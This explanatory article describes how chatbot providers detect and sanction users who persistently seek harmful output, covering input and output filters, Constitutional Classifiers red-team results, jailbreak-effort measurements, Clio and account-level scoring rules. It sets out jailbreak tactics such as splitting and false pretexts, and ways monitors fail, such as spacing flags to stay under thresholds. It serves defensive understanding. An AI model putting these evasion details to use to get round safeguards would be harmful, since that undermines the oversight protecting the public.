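# How chatbot providers detect and act against users who repeatedly try to obtain harmful output

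## How a chatbot service is built and what sustained manipulation means

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer ordinary-language requests with text, code or images. The companies that run them forbid some uses, such as writing malware, planning violence and making sexual images of real people without their consent, and build safeguards to block output for those uses. Some users respond to a refusal by rewording the request, inventing a reason for it or breaking it into pieces, sometimes over many conversations. Sustained manipulation means repeated attempts by one user or group, within or across sessions, to steer a model into output it should refuse. A session is one conversation between a user and a model.

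A provider is the organisation that runs a chatbot service for users, whether or not it built the model. Providers try to block harmful answers, and they also act against the accounts of users who try to obtain them, with measures ranging from a warning to a ban. A provider needs little more than the exchange in question to block an answer, but judging a user requires a record of that user's earlier conduct, which most parts of a chatbot service cannot access.

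### The path of a request

Users normally log in to an account before sending a request. The account is the provider's record of one customer, and it links sessions that would otherwise look unrelated. Providers can also attach checks to accounts. For example, Anthropic's *Safeguards*, the index of help pages for users of its Claude models, lists identity verification and age assurance.

An input filter may then check the message. A filter is a separate program that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. It is often a classifier model, an AI system that sorts content into categories. A flag is a record that a filter or human reviewer has identified an exchange as a likely violation. Simple filters check one message at a time, while others consider the whole session so far. A filter can use account history only if the provider supplies it.

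If the message passes, it reaches the model, which has been taught to decline harmful requests through refusal training. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, distinguish this internal safeguard from the filters outside the model. They describe a common method that uses human feedback on how harmful and how helpful the model's answers are to guide further training. The model works from the text of the current session, plus whatever the service adds, such as notes from earlier chats. A user who has been refused fifty times can therefore open a new session in which the model's input contains no record of those refusals.

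An output filter checks the answer, sometimes while the model is still producing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model family released in July 2026, describes an example. For higher-risk uses of two of the three models, classifiers track patterns in the internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it generates text. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output while a second check examines it, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. Another system scans the messages in every conversation in two steps. A fast classifier picks out content related to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity. A specially trained reasoning model then classifies the response by threat type and blocks it if the risk is high.

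*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), an experiment that filtered a model's input and output, lists four possible outcomes for a request: the filter blocks the input, the model refuses, the filter blocks the output, or the user gets an answer. Commercial services also have options between stopping a request and answering it normally. Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt during a conversation to steer its response, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). When a request triggers the biology filter on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, a less capable model receives it instead, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

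OpenAI logs exchanges made through its API, the programming interface that other companies' software uses to access its models. The logs can include prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or the company reasonably needs them to prevent harm.

Providers later review such logs, and can then examine an account's whole history, as far back as their records go. No user is waiting for a reply, so they can use slower tools. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to find jailbreaks and attempts at them. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. The company also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for signs of account-level trouble, which can expose conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate. Microsoft,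 which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, scores patterns of use by how often harmful content appears and how severe it is, and treats recurring jailbreak attempts as a sign of intent. Combining signals from many sessions of one account to judge the user's overall conduct is called account-level monitoring.

A provider that keeps no log loses much of this. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, OpenAI does not keep some business customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that the company's existing safeguards for these customers evaluate each interaction individually, although some risks become visible only across several. Its examples were people who repeatedly probe safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. OpenAI's answer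 is a system that automatically looks for patterns across related interactions and reports the type of risk to staff without showing them the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this approach with Anthropic's insistence on logs.

Account history has also begun to affect real-time safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the Astra model refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher-risk, and monitoring of high-risk users draws on more context.

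### What counts as sustained manipulation

Sustained manipulation is a pattern of behavior, and a jailbreak is one possible result. A user can try for weeks without achieving a jailbreak, or stumble on one at the first attempt. Providers' rules can cover attempts as well as results. Google, for example, counts attempts to circumvent safety protections as misuse of its generative AI products, along with attempts to obtain the forbidden content.

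Sustained manipulation takes a few main forms. In rewording, the user repeats a request in different words, another language or another format until one version succeeds. In gradual escalation, the user starts with an innocent question and moves toward the forbidden one in small steps. In a false pretext, the user makes a false claim that would justify the request if it were true, such as having a job in a laboratory or permission to test a computer system. In splitting, the user asks for the parts of a harmful task separately, so that no single request reveals the whole.

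Pretexts work partly because the model cannot check them. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 model accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than its Opus 5 model did. Splitting and escalation exploit the fact that each check covers only a small part of a user's activity. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that a message may seem harmless on its own while the pattern in a long conversation, or across conversations, suggests something more concerning.

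A single bad request is weaker evidence of bad intent than a series of them. It may come from curiosity, ignorance of the rules or clumsy wording, and a refusal often settles the matter. However, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately once it has established a bannable offence, and it has a zero-tolerance policy on the use of its tools to assist violence. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI expects "persistent probing" to be the main route by which attackers would try to cause severe harm with its models. It hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over several steps. It therefore worries less about a single answer that slips past one safeguard, and expects frequent refusals or bans to hinder the attacker.

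In one form of prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and the model follows them while working for the user. The account holder is then the victim, so a suspension would punish the wrong person. OpenAI measures resistance to jailbreaks and to prompt injection separately. The term "prompt injection" has no settled meaning, though. OpenAI also uses "direct" prompt injection for cases where the user is the attacker, and Google gives prompt injection as its example of an attempt to circumvent safety protections.

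Rudeness is not sustained manipulation either, unless the user is rude in order to push the model toward forbidden output. Swearing at a chatbot for an hour does not qualify without that purpose.

### Who does it

Some persistent users are curious and treat the safeguards as a puzzle, while others think they were refused without good reason. Gao and colleagues analysed Reddit discussions of six generative AI tools and found that the filters blocked a great deal of malicious content, but their failures often frustrated people doing creative work. A writer whose harmless scene is blocked has an obvious motive to rephrase it.

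Some users try to obtain sexual content. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model generate a new final answer for past ChatGPT conversations. It used the results to forecast that about 70 in every 100,000 of the model's answers would contain disallowed sexual content, compared with 8.6 in 100,000 for harassment. The forecast measures the model's answers rather than users' motives, so it is only a rough guide to how many people seek such material.

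Fraudsters and state-backed groups may account for less of the daily traffic, but they are a more serious concern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, run by suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals, commercial spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals, among others. One network of fake dating apps existed to defraud its users. One hacktivist used stolen API keys, the credentials that software uses to log in, and so appeared under somebody else's account. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases and cautions that they are not typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how common such actors are.

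Security professionals break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, and red-teamers do the same to AI models, often at the provider's request. Their prompts can be identical to a criminal's. For high-risk security work, Anthropic distinguishes the two by who is doing the work and under what authorization, but the prompt may not include either fact. Providers have therefore opened separate routes for testers. Anthropic invites security researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for disclosing software flaws, and OpenAI relaxes some restrictions for defenders and researchers it has vetted.

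### Apps, programming interfaces and downloadable models

A provider's options for dealing with any of these people depend on how they reach the model. In a consumer app such as ChatGPT, the user is usually the account holder, and one company can control every layer from login to review.

An API can put another company between the model's developer and the user. A shop that builds a customer-service assistant, for example, holds the account with the developer and passes on messages from its own customers, perhaps thousands of them. The shop is also a provider, since it runs a service for users. The developer receives all the messages under a single account and may be unable to distinguish one persistent attacker from the other users unless the shop marks which user sent each message. OpenAI accepts a "safety identifier" for this purpose, which lets it act against one end user without acting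 against the others. Anthropic makes such identifiers optional and asks its API customers to hash them, which turns them into codes that conceal the original. Microsoft also relies on user information sent by its customers when it looks for abusive end users.

Much of the policing then falls to the company between the model developer and the users. Anthropic suggests that its API customers consider requiring users to create an account, and that they warn, throttle or suspend those who repeatedly violate its policies. Such guidance is not always binding. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the safeguards that AI companies document, classes OpenAI's advice on verifying customers' identity as advisory. It also records that OpenAI's toolkit for building AI agents provides the framework for input and output filters, while OpenAI's customers define the rules.

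When people download a model and run it themselves, its developer cannot see how they use it. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. Users do not log in or send messages through the developer's servers, so the developer has no logs to check or accounts to suspend and may never learn of misuse. Refusal training is built into the weights, although a user can weaken it with further training. Filters are separate from the weights. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of notes on a family of downloadable models from Meta, reports that the company advises deploying them within a larger system with guardrails, for which it offers tools such as the safety classifier Llama Guard 4. A person who runs the model at home to avoid safeguards can leave those tools out. A company that hosts the same model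 for the public, with logins and logs, becomes a provider and can act against accounts.

### False positives and base rates

A false positive is a harmless exchange or account that a filter or reviewer wrongly marks as a violation. Providers deliberately accept some of these errors. Anthropic, for example, sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, and a wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through. It launched Fable 5 with filters that stopped almost all biology questions. In August 2026 it introduced a revised filter that, in its own testing, cut the number of biology-related requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Harmless and dangerous requests are hard to tell apart in biology. For example, the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, had to isolate toxic components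 of snake venom.

Mistakes also occur in small experiments. The filter in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* blocked 24 harmless prompts from one test set before they reached the model. The program that counted refusals also wrongly recorded one when the model had answered a question about pineapples joining political parties.

A false positive on a single message may briefly annoy the user, but one on an account can cut off their access to the service. The errors can also compound, because a user whose harmless question is blocked may rephrase it and try again, collecting more flags and a record that resembles sustained manipulation.

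How much a provider can trust a flag depends on the base rate, which is the share of all accounts that are abusive. If that share is tiny, even an accurate filter can flag mostly innocent users, because they so greatly outnumber abusive ones. Airport metal detectors have the same problem, since hardly anyone carries a weapon and most alarms come from belts and keys. OpenAI's forecast of 8.6 harassing answers in 100,000 suggests that some kinds of disallowed output are very rare in ordinary traffic. However, the forecast is not a base rate, because it counts answers rather than accounts, and one persistent user can produce many such answers.

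Some providers review a flag further before imposing a sanction. At OpenAI, trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and any pattern of behaviour. Microsoft may use another AI model to confirm the first result, and can bring in human reviewers when the automated result is too uncertain.

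## Why refusal training and single-conversation filters fail under repetition

A safeguard that stops almost every attempt can still fail against a user who keeps trying. Suppose each attempt produces the forbidden output with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 per cent, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 300 attempts give 95 per cent. Cutting p to 0.1 per cent raises the number of attempts needed for a 95 per cent chance to about 3,000. Most people would tire before typing that many messages by hand, but a program can send them easily.

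Getting harmful output from early chatbots took much less persistence. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reported that the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ran the same attacks five times in a row against four models, which gave harmful responses in 90 to 100 per cent of cases. If one success in five attempts counted, and the attempts were independent, a 37 per cent success rate per attempt would produce the 90 per cent figure.

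Real attempts are not fully independent. A refusal can show the user what to change, so later attempts may be better than earlier ones. A success raises the odds even more, because the user can often reuse the approach that worked, and p for the next question may be close to 1. Both effects make the formula underestimate how often a persistent user succeeds.

Other effects make the formula too pessimistic. Someone who pastes in the same message 100 times gains less than it suggests, because a classifier normally gives identical text an identical score. Some requests may also never succeed, however often they are tried. If half of all requests succeed 2 per cent of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 1 per cent, but 300 attempts at a randomly chosen request have about a 50 per cent chance of success instead of 95. The provider can also fix the weakness or suspend the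 account, which caps n.

### Limits of checking one conversation at a time

A new session normally carries no record of earlier refusals, so a user who starts again after each failure can make more attempts without lowering the chance that each one succeeds. Continuing the same conversation can also work, and in August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A refusal at the tenth message is therefore weak evidence of what the model will do at the two-hundredth, and testing only short exchanges can make a model look safer than it is.

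Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts can defeat even a filter that reads the whole session. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a monitor that kept a running score of the evidence in a conversation. Suspicious messages raised the score, ordinary ones lowered it towards zero, and the monitor stopped the conversation if the score crossed a threshold. In 87.9 per cent of the successful jailbreaks, the score never crossed the threshold because splitting the task had made each message look ordinary.

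The test covered six downloadable models and used prompts from public sources. The original design for such monitors did not specify how to add up the evidence, so the researchers chose a standard statistical rule. The 87.9 per cent figure therefore applies to their version of the monitor and is weak evidence about the filters of large commercial services. It does show that access to the whole conversation is not enough if the filter scores each message separately and then adds up the scores. Another defence in the same audit looked for the statistically unusual text common in machine-generated attacks. It caught none of the fluent, ordinary-sounding prompts in 3,000 records.

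According to *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), research on attacks is well ahead of research on defences, and most published attacks need only the access any customer has.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the strongest published results for a defence that works within one conversation. The defence places one filter on the model's input and another on its output, and is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field. A non-expert trying to make a chemical weapon would need reliable answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that unlocked a single answer would be of limited use.

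Training the classifiers starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that separates permitted content from restricted content. One version permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts advice on acquiring controlled chemicals. A model without refusal training uses the rules to write questions and answers of both kinds. Automated tools then translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks, including some that extend over several turns. Outside contractors supply harmless questions, which teach the classifiers what to allow. If a new danger emerges, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new training data.

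The input classifier reads the prompt. After each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the answer stops. The user has already seen the text up to that point, so the classifier has to recognise a harmful answer before the important details appear.

For the main test, Anthropic invited 405 people from 800 applicants through HackerOne. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with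 a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports. The questions also differed in difficulty, which a single value of p for "weapons questions" would hide. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest.

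The participants had some advantages over a real attacker. Anthropic explained the system's architecture and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had passed before allowing one retry. Many of the best reports exploited the grading instead of the classifiers, for example with very long answers that scored points through volume. However, payment began once answers contained half the full detail, so participants had less reason to look for anything better.

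Sharma and colleagues also tested each safeguard's contribution on a sample of the participants' prompts. About 16 per cent succeeded against a model without refusal training and about 14 per cent against one with it. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2 per cent, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5 per cent. If every prompt were an independent attempt, a user would need about 20 tries for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success against refusal training alone, and about 600 against the full system. The first two rates are low partly because many participants had reworded the questions until little harmful content remained.

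This prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site. The researchers then built a smaller, less strict version that covered chemical weapons. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86 per cent of the time against a model with refusal training alone and 4.4 per cent of the time with the new classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

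Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it and sent more than 300,000 messages. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout. It suggested that in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness it found.

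### Judging the question and answer together

Further tests exposed a weakness in filtering input and output separately. Some attackers scattered the parts of a harmful request through harmless material, which the input filter passed. Others had the model answer in disguised language, which the output filter could not interpret without seeing the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier" that replaces the two filters and reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Fragments that look harmless in the prompt often become recognisable once the model starts to reassemble them.

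The exchange classifier cut the rate of serious breaches by about half, but it cost 50 per cent more to run than the earlier pair. To save money, the researchers tried a two-stage system in which a small classifier checked every exchange and passed about 10 per cent of them to a larger one. The small classifier can be cheap to run and oversensitive because its false alarms use some computing time but do not lead to refusals.

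The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations the model already computes. The probe averaged its scores over neighbouring tokens so one odd word would not set it off. It passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combined the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The combination worked better than either alone because the two tended to make different mistakes.

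Anthropic again paid red-teamers, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The researchers counted a breach as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious breaches | Red-team queries | Breaches per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost of the safeguard (earlier pair = 100) |
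|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one serious breach took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. The fall in cost is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain because there were so few breaches. At the original pair's breach rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 breaches on average, but would produce one or none by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The comparison is also less certain because Anthropic changed some of the questions and the rewards between campaigns, and the systems protected different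 Claude models.

A bounty programme may also miss the most capable attackers. The paid participants had found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues reported that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### How much effort experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the early five-attempt tests, has continued to measure how long its experts take to break commercial models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. The institute still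 found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

The improvement is uneven even within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The talk attributed progress to effort and investment in safeguards rather than to more capable models. If so, the 40-fold gain reflects where a company concentrates its defences and cannot be extended to fraud, harassment or other misuse.

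Tests in 2026 gave similar times. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the red team said it broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtained hacking tips in about six hours. In another case, a model refused a request for a lethal mixture but supplied a recipe after thousands of automated prompts. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems. Automation makes hours of expert effort a less reliable measure, because an expert can build a tool once and let it make the remaining attempts.

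Providers differ in how well their models resist known jailbreak techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 study by the research organisation FAR.AI, tested four companies' flagship models with 1,000 random combinations of these techniques. A combination counted as universal if it worked more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one of five fields, which covered cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass casualties. Of the 1,000 combinations, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 on average for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

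When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither set of tests produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models from the same company were not always safer. Grok 4.5 resisted the biological jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks for it than for Grok 4.3.

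Zero successes in 1,000 random trials are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Timm and colleagues also used fixed attacks, with at most a prepared follow-up message. They deliberately excluded methods that adapt to a model's responses, as a persistent user does. Their results are therefore good evidence that Grok and Gemini were vulnerable, but much weaker evidence that Claude and GPT could withstand sustained manipulation.

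### Stricter filters and refused users

One way to lower p is to lower the threshold, which is the classifier score at which the provider blocks an exchange. A lower threshold catches more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless questions. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within set limits. One limit was at most a 0.5 percentage point increase on a collection of real multi-turn conversations with ChatGPT.

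Repetition also makes honest users more likely to be refused at least once. If 0.38 per cent of harmless conversations led to an extra refusal, and these refusals were spread evenly, someone who had 100 such conversations would have about a 32 per cent chance of at least one. At the 0.05 per cent rate of Anthropic's later system, the chance over 100 queries would be about 5 per cent. In practice the refusals are not spread evenly. The increase that Sharma and colleagues measured was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher would get more of the extra refusals than a novelist.

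Better design can ease the trade-off. The exchange classifier had about half the breach rate of the earlier pair and also refused less ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues had already used an improved method to train new classifiers on the prototype's full range of weapons topics. Their false-positive rate was about 1.74 per cent, compared with the prototype's 44 per cent refusal rate. They also let through fewer of the red-teamers' old prompts, although no red-teamer had yet attacked them directly. Even with the best classifier it can build, a provider still has to choose a threshold, and reducing p further means refusing more legitimate requests.

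### Making abuse costly

One reply to the arithmetic is that safeguards only have to make abuse take more effort than it is worth. The best-protected systems offer some support for this view. The one serious breach of Anthropic's final system took a skilled person 30 hours, and a casual user is unlikely to spend that long. Complex tasks also require several successes. Based on their best participant's record, Sharma and colleagues assumed a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step of a scientific process. At that rate, an attacker would get detailed answers to every step of a ten-step process about 0.6 per cent of the time.

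Jailbreaks can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, which it normally answered with 74.2 per cent accuracy. Two jailbreaks that disguised the text reduced its accuracy to 32.3 and 49 per cent. Since one jailbreak reduced accuracy much less than the other, attackers may find another method that reduces it even less.

The argument is weaker where safeguards are easy to break. Having to spend $58 or ten minutes of an expert's time would deter hardly anyone with a serious plan. If one company's safeguards are hard to break, an attacker may switch to a competitor. And once someone finds a universal jailbreak, they can use it for many questions or give it to people who could never have found it themselves, at least until the provider notices and repairs the weakness.

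Persistent attackers accumulate many more refusals than ordinary users. Red-teamers working on Anthropic's final system sent about 114 queries an hour on average, which would come to about 3,400 in 30 hours. The researchers counted only participants for whom the classifiers refused more than 5 per cent of queries, which implies at least 170 refusals for someone who sent 3,400. An ordinary user who sent that many would have about two. A filter confined to one conversation cannot detect this difference, but a monitor that has records of earlier sessions can, and the attacker then also risks losing the account.

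Anthropic has decided that its current protections are not enough for its most capable models. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that general release of its new frontier models would wait for better misuse filters. He still considers a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the aim as keeping safety and security measures in step with the pace of development. The delay is consistent with the low breach rates that Anthropic published in January 2026, because the harm from a jailbreak depends on what the model can do. If a new model could be much more useful for building a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack, a value of p that was tolerable for its predecessor could be too high.

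## Detecting repeated attempts across an account's conversations

In account-level monitoring, the provider flags suspicious exchanges, attaches each flag to an account and combines the account's flags into a score. It then ranks accounts by score and summarises the worst cases for human reviewers, who decide what to do. Providers describe parts of this process in public but rarely give their formulas or thresholds.

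### From a flag to a decision

Many flags come from filters that check live traffic. Providers need more than one kind of filter because each misses things that another catches. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) compared a list of telltale words and phrases with a moderation classifier on 1.5 million user messages from a chatbot arena, a site where visitors compare models. At least one of the two flagged 4.96 per cent of messages. But the list and the classifier's harassment category both flagged only about 7 per cent of the messages that either one flagged. The list caught attempts to override a model's rules that the classifier missed, because such attempts often contain no abusive language. However, an audit found that only 1.3 per cent of the list's hate-speech hits were correct.

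It is harder to link a flag to the right person when one business account serves many end users. Microsoft has two separate systems on Azure. One is its own abuse monitoring, which assesses the customer's use of the service. The other is a tool that gives the customer a score for each potentially abusive end user and leaves any action to the customer. A breakdown of these users' harmful requests by category is planned.

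Microsoft has not disclosed a formula for combining the frequency and severity of harmful content. In its healthcare agent service, Microsoft blocks end users from generated answers if they send several problematic prompts in a short period. The organisation that runs the service can read the logged prompts and lift the block.

Ranking is necessary because reviewers have limited time. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, and its staff are unlikely to have read each account's history closely.

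A model can do the first reading for human reviewers. In Anthropic's version, called hierarchical summarisation, the model summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries. This can expose a click farm, for example, which produces fake clicks or engagement in bulk. The monitoring model works from a list of possible harms but is also instructed to flag overtly harmful use that the list does not precisely describe. Reviewers then look at the cases it flags. A summary may omit a detail that explains a suspicious request, so it helps if a reviewer who is considering a ban reads the original text too.

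Authorised Microsoft employees confirm or correct the automated judgement, following set guidelines. They can open a customer's prompts only on secured workstations and only after a team manager has approved the request. Once abusive behaviour reaches a threshold, Microsoft notifies the customer and takes action. Microsoft does not carry out this human review for customers it has approved for modified abuse monitoring.

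Users may see no sign that a provider is tracking repeated violations. *The Violation State* (2026) describes a test that triggered ChatGPT's copyright safeguards in 30 sessions. Each new session began with no warning or extra scrutiny. The paper suggests that ChatGPT's safeguards worked only within a session, but allows that account-level systems might act over a longer period than the experiment covered. The test is good evidence of what a user sees after 30 minor violations, but weak evidence of what OpenAI records. Copyright violations are also less serious than those involving weapons or violence. OpenAI has since said that its Astra model treats accounts differently according to their risk rating.

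### Clio and its successors

Flags work best for harms that someone has anticipated. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that looks for patterns without starting from a list of harms. Claude extracts attributes from each conversation, such as its topic, language and number of turns. Clio then groups similar conversations, gives each group a title and a summary that leaves out private details, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. It omits groups with too few users or conversations.

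Anthropic's announcement *Clio* (2024) describes a network of automated accounts that, in late September 2024, was using similarly structured prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern across accounts did, and the company removed the network.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing classifiers. The two broadly agreed on which groups of conversations were concerning, with a correlation of 0.71. Clio caught some forbidden content that the classifiers had missed because the user had asked for a translation. It also showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers asking for CV advice, programmers asking about network security, and *Dungeons & Dragons* players discussing combat statistics. Because people keep asking about their jobs and hobbies, these mistakes tend to affect the same accounts repeatedly.

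A lone persistent user could be hard to find with Clio, because the minimum group size that protects privacy can also hide someone whose conversations are unlike anyone else's. Anthropic's enforcement staff could identify the accounts in a suspicious group, but in 2024 the company did not let Clio's results trigger automatic sanctions. Hierarchical summarisation later complemented Clio by summarising individual interactions and then combining those summaries.

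Clio became Anthropic Insights in August 2026, and three outside research groups have designed studies for it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a scheme that lets business customers keep some of the data for misuse detection in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

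### Three ways to combine flags

To see how scoring works, suppose that 1 in 10,000 of a provider's accounts is abusive. Suppose also that its filters flag 20 per cent of an abuser's sessions and 0.1 per cent of an ordinary user's.

The simplest score is the number of flags an account has received in a recent time window. At time t, this counts every flag whose time tᵢ satisfies t − W < tᵢ ≤ t, where W is the length of the window. The provider acts when the count reaches a limit k. This rule is easy to explain to users and reviewers. With a limit of three flags in seven days, however, someone who is flagged every three and a half days never reaches the limit, despite receiving about 104 flags a year. The count also isn't adjusted for how much a person uses the service. If 0.1 per cent of harmless sessions are wrongly flagged, a developer who runs 1,000 harmless sessions in a week has about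 an 8 per cent chance of three or more flags.

A decaying sum avoids the sudden drop when a flag leaves the window. Each flag starts with a weight w, which can reflect its severity, and loses half its value every h days:

S(t) = Σ wᵢ × 2^(−(t − tᵢ)/h)

To update the score, the provider reduces the old total for the time that has passed and adds the weight of any new flag. It only needs to store the latest total and its date, which may allow it to delete older text sooner. A patient user can still stay under the limit. With a half-life of 30 days and a weight of 1, one flag every 30 days gives a score that approaches 2 (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) but never reaches the limit of 3. As with the window count, harmless sessions do not lower the score, so heavy users are again at a disadvantage.

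A sequential likelihood-ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, counts unflagged sessions as evidence too. Let p₁ be the chance that a filter flags an abuser's session and p₀ the chance that it flags an ordinary user's. After each session the provider adds one of two numbers to the account's score:

- ln(p₁/p₀) if the session has a flag
- ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it has none

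For the invented provider, a flagged session adds 5.30 to the account's score and an unflagged one subtracts 0.22. The provider chooses the error rates it will tolerate: α is the share of ordinary users wrongly classed as abusive, and β is the share of abusers missed. It treats the account as abusive when the score reaches about ln((1 − β)/α), and as ordinary when it falls to about ln(β/(1 − α)). If α is one in a million and β is 10 per cent, those limits are 13.7 and −2.3. Two flagged sessions are too few to reach the upper limit, but three in ten sessions bring the score to 14.3.

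This test needs fewer observations on average than any other with the same error rates, provided that sessions are independent and there are only two possible flag rates, both known. But it stops once it reaches a verdict. If an account's first eleven sessions were unflagged, the test would clear it and miss any abuse that came later.

For continuous monitoring, engineers often use a variant called CUSUM (cumulative sum). It adds the same numbers but never lets the score fall below zero: Gₙ = max(0, Gₙ₋₁ + zₙ), where zₙ is the number for the latest session. A long clean record therefore can't offset later suspicious sessions. CUSUM never permanently clears an account, so even an ordinary user will eventually trigger an alarm. With the alarm threshold at 13.7 and the invented rates, that would take at least 900,000 sessions on average.

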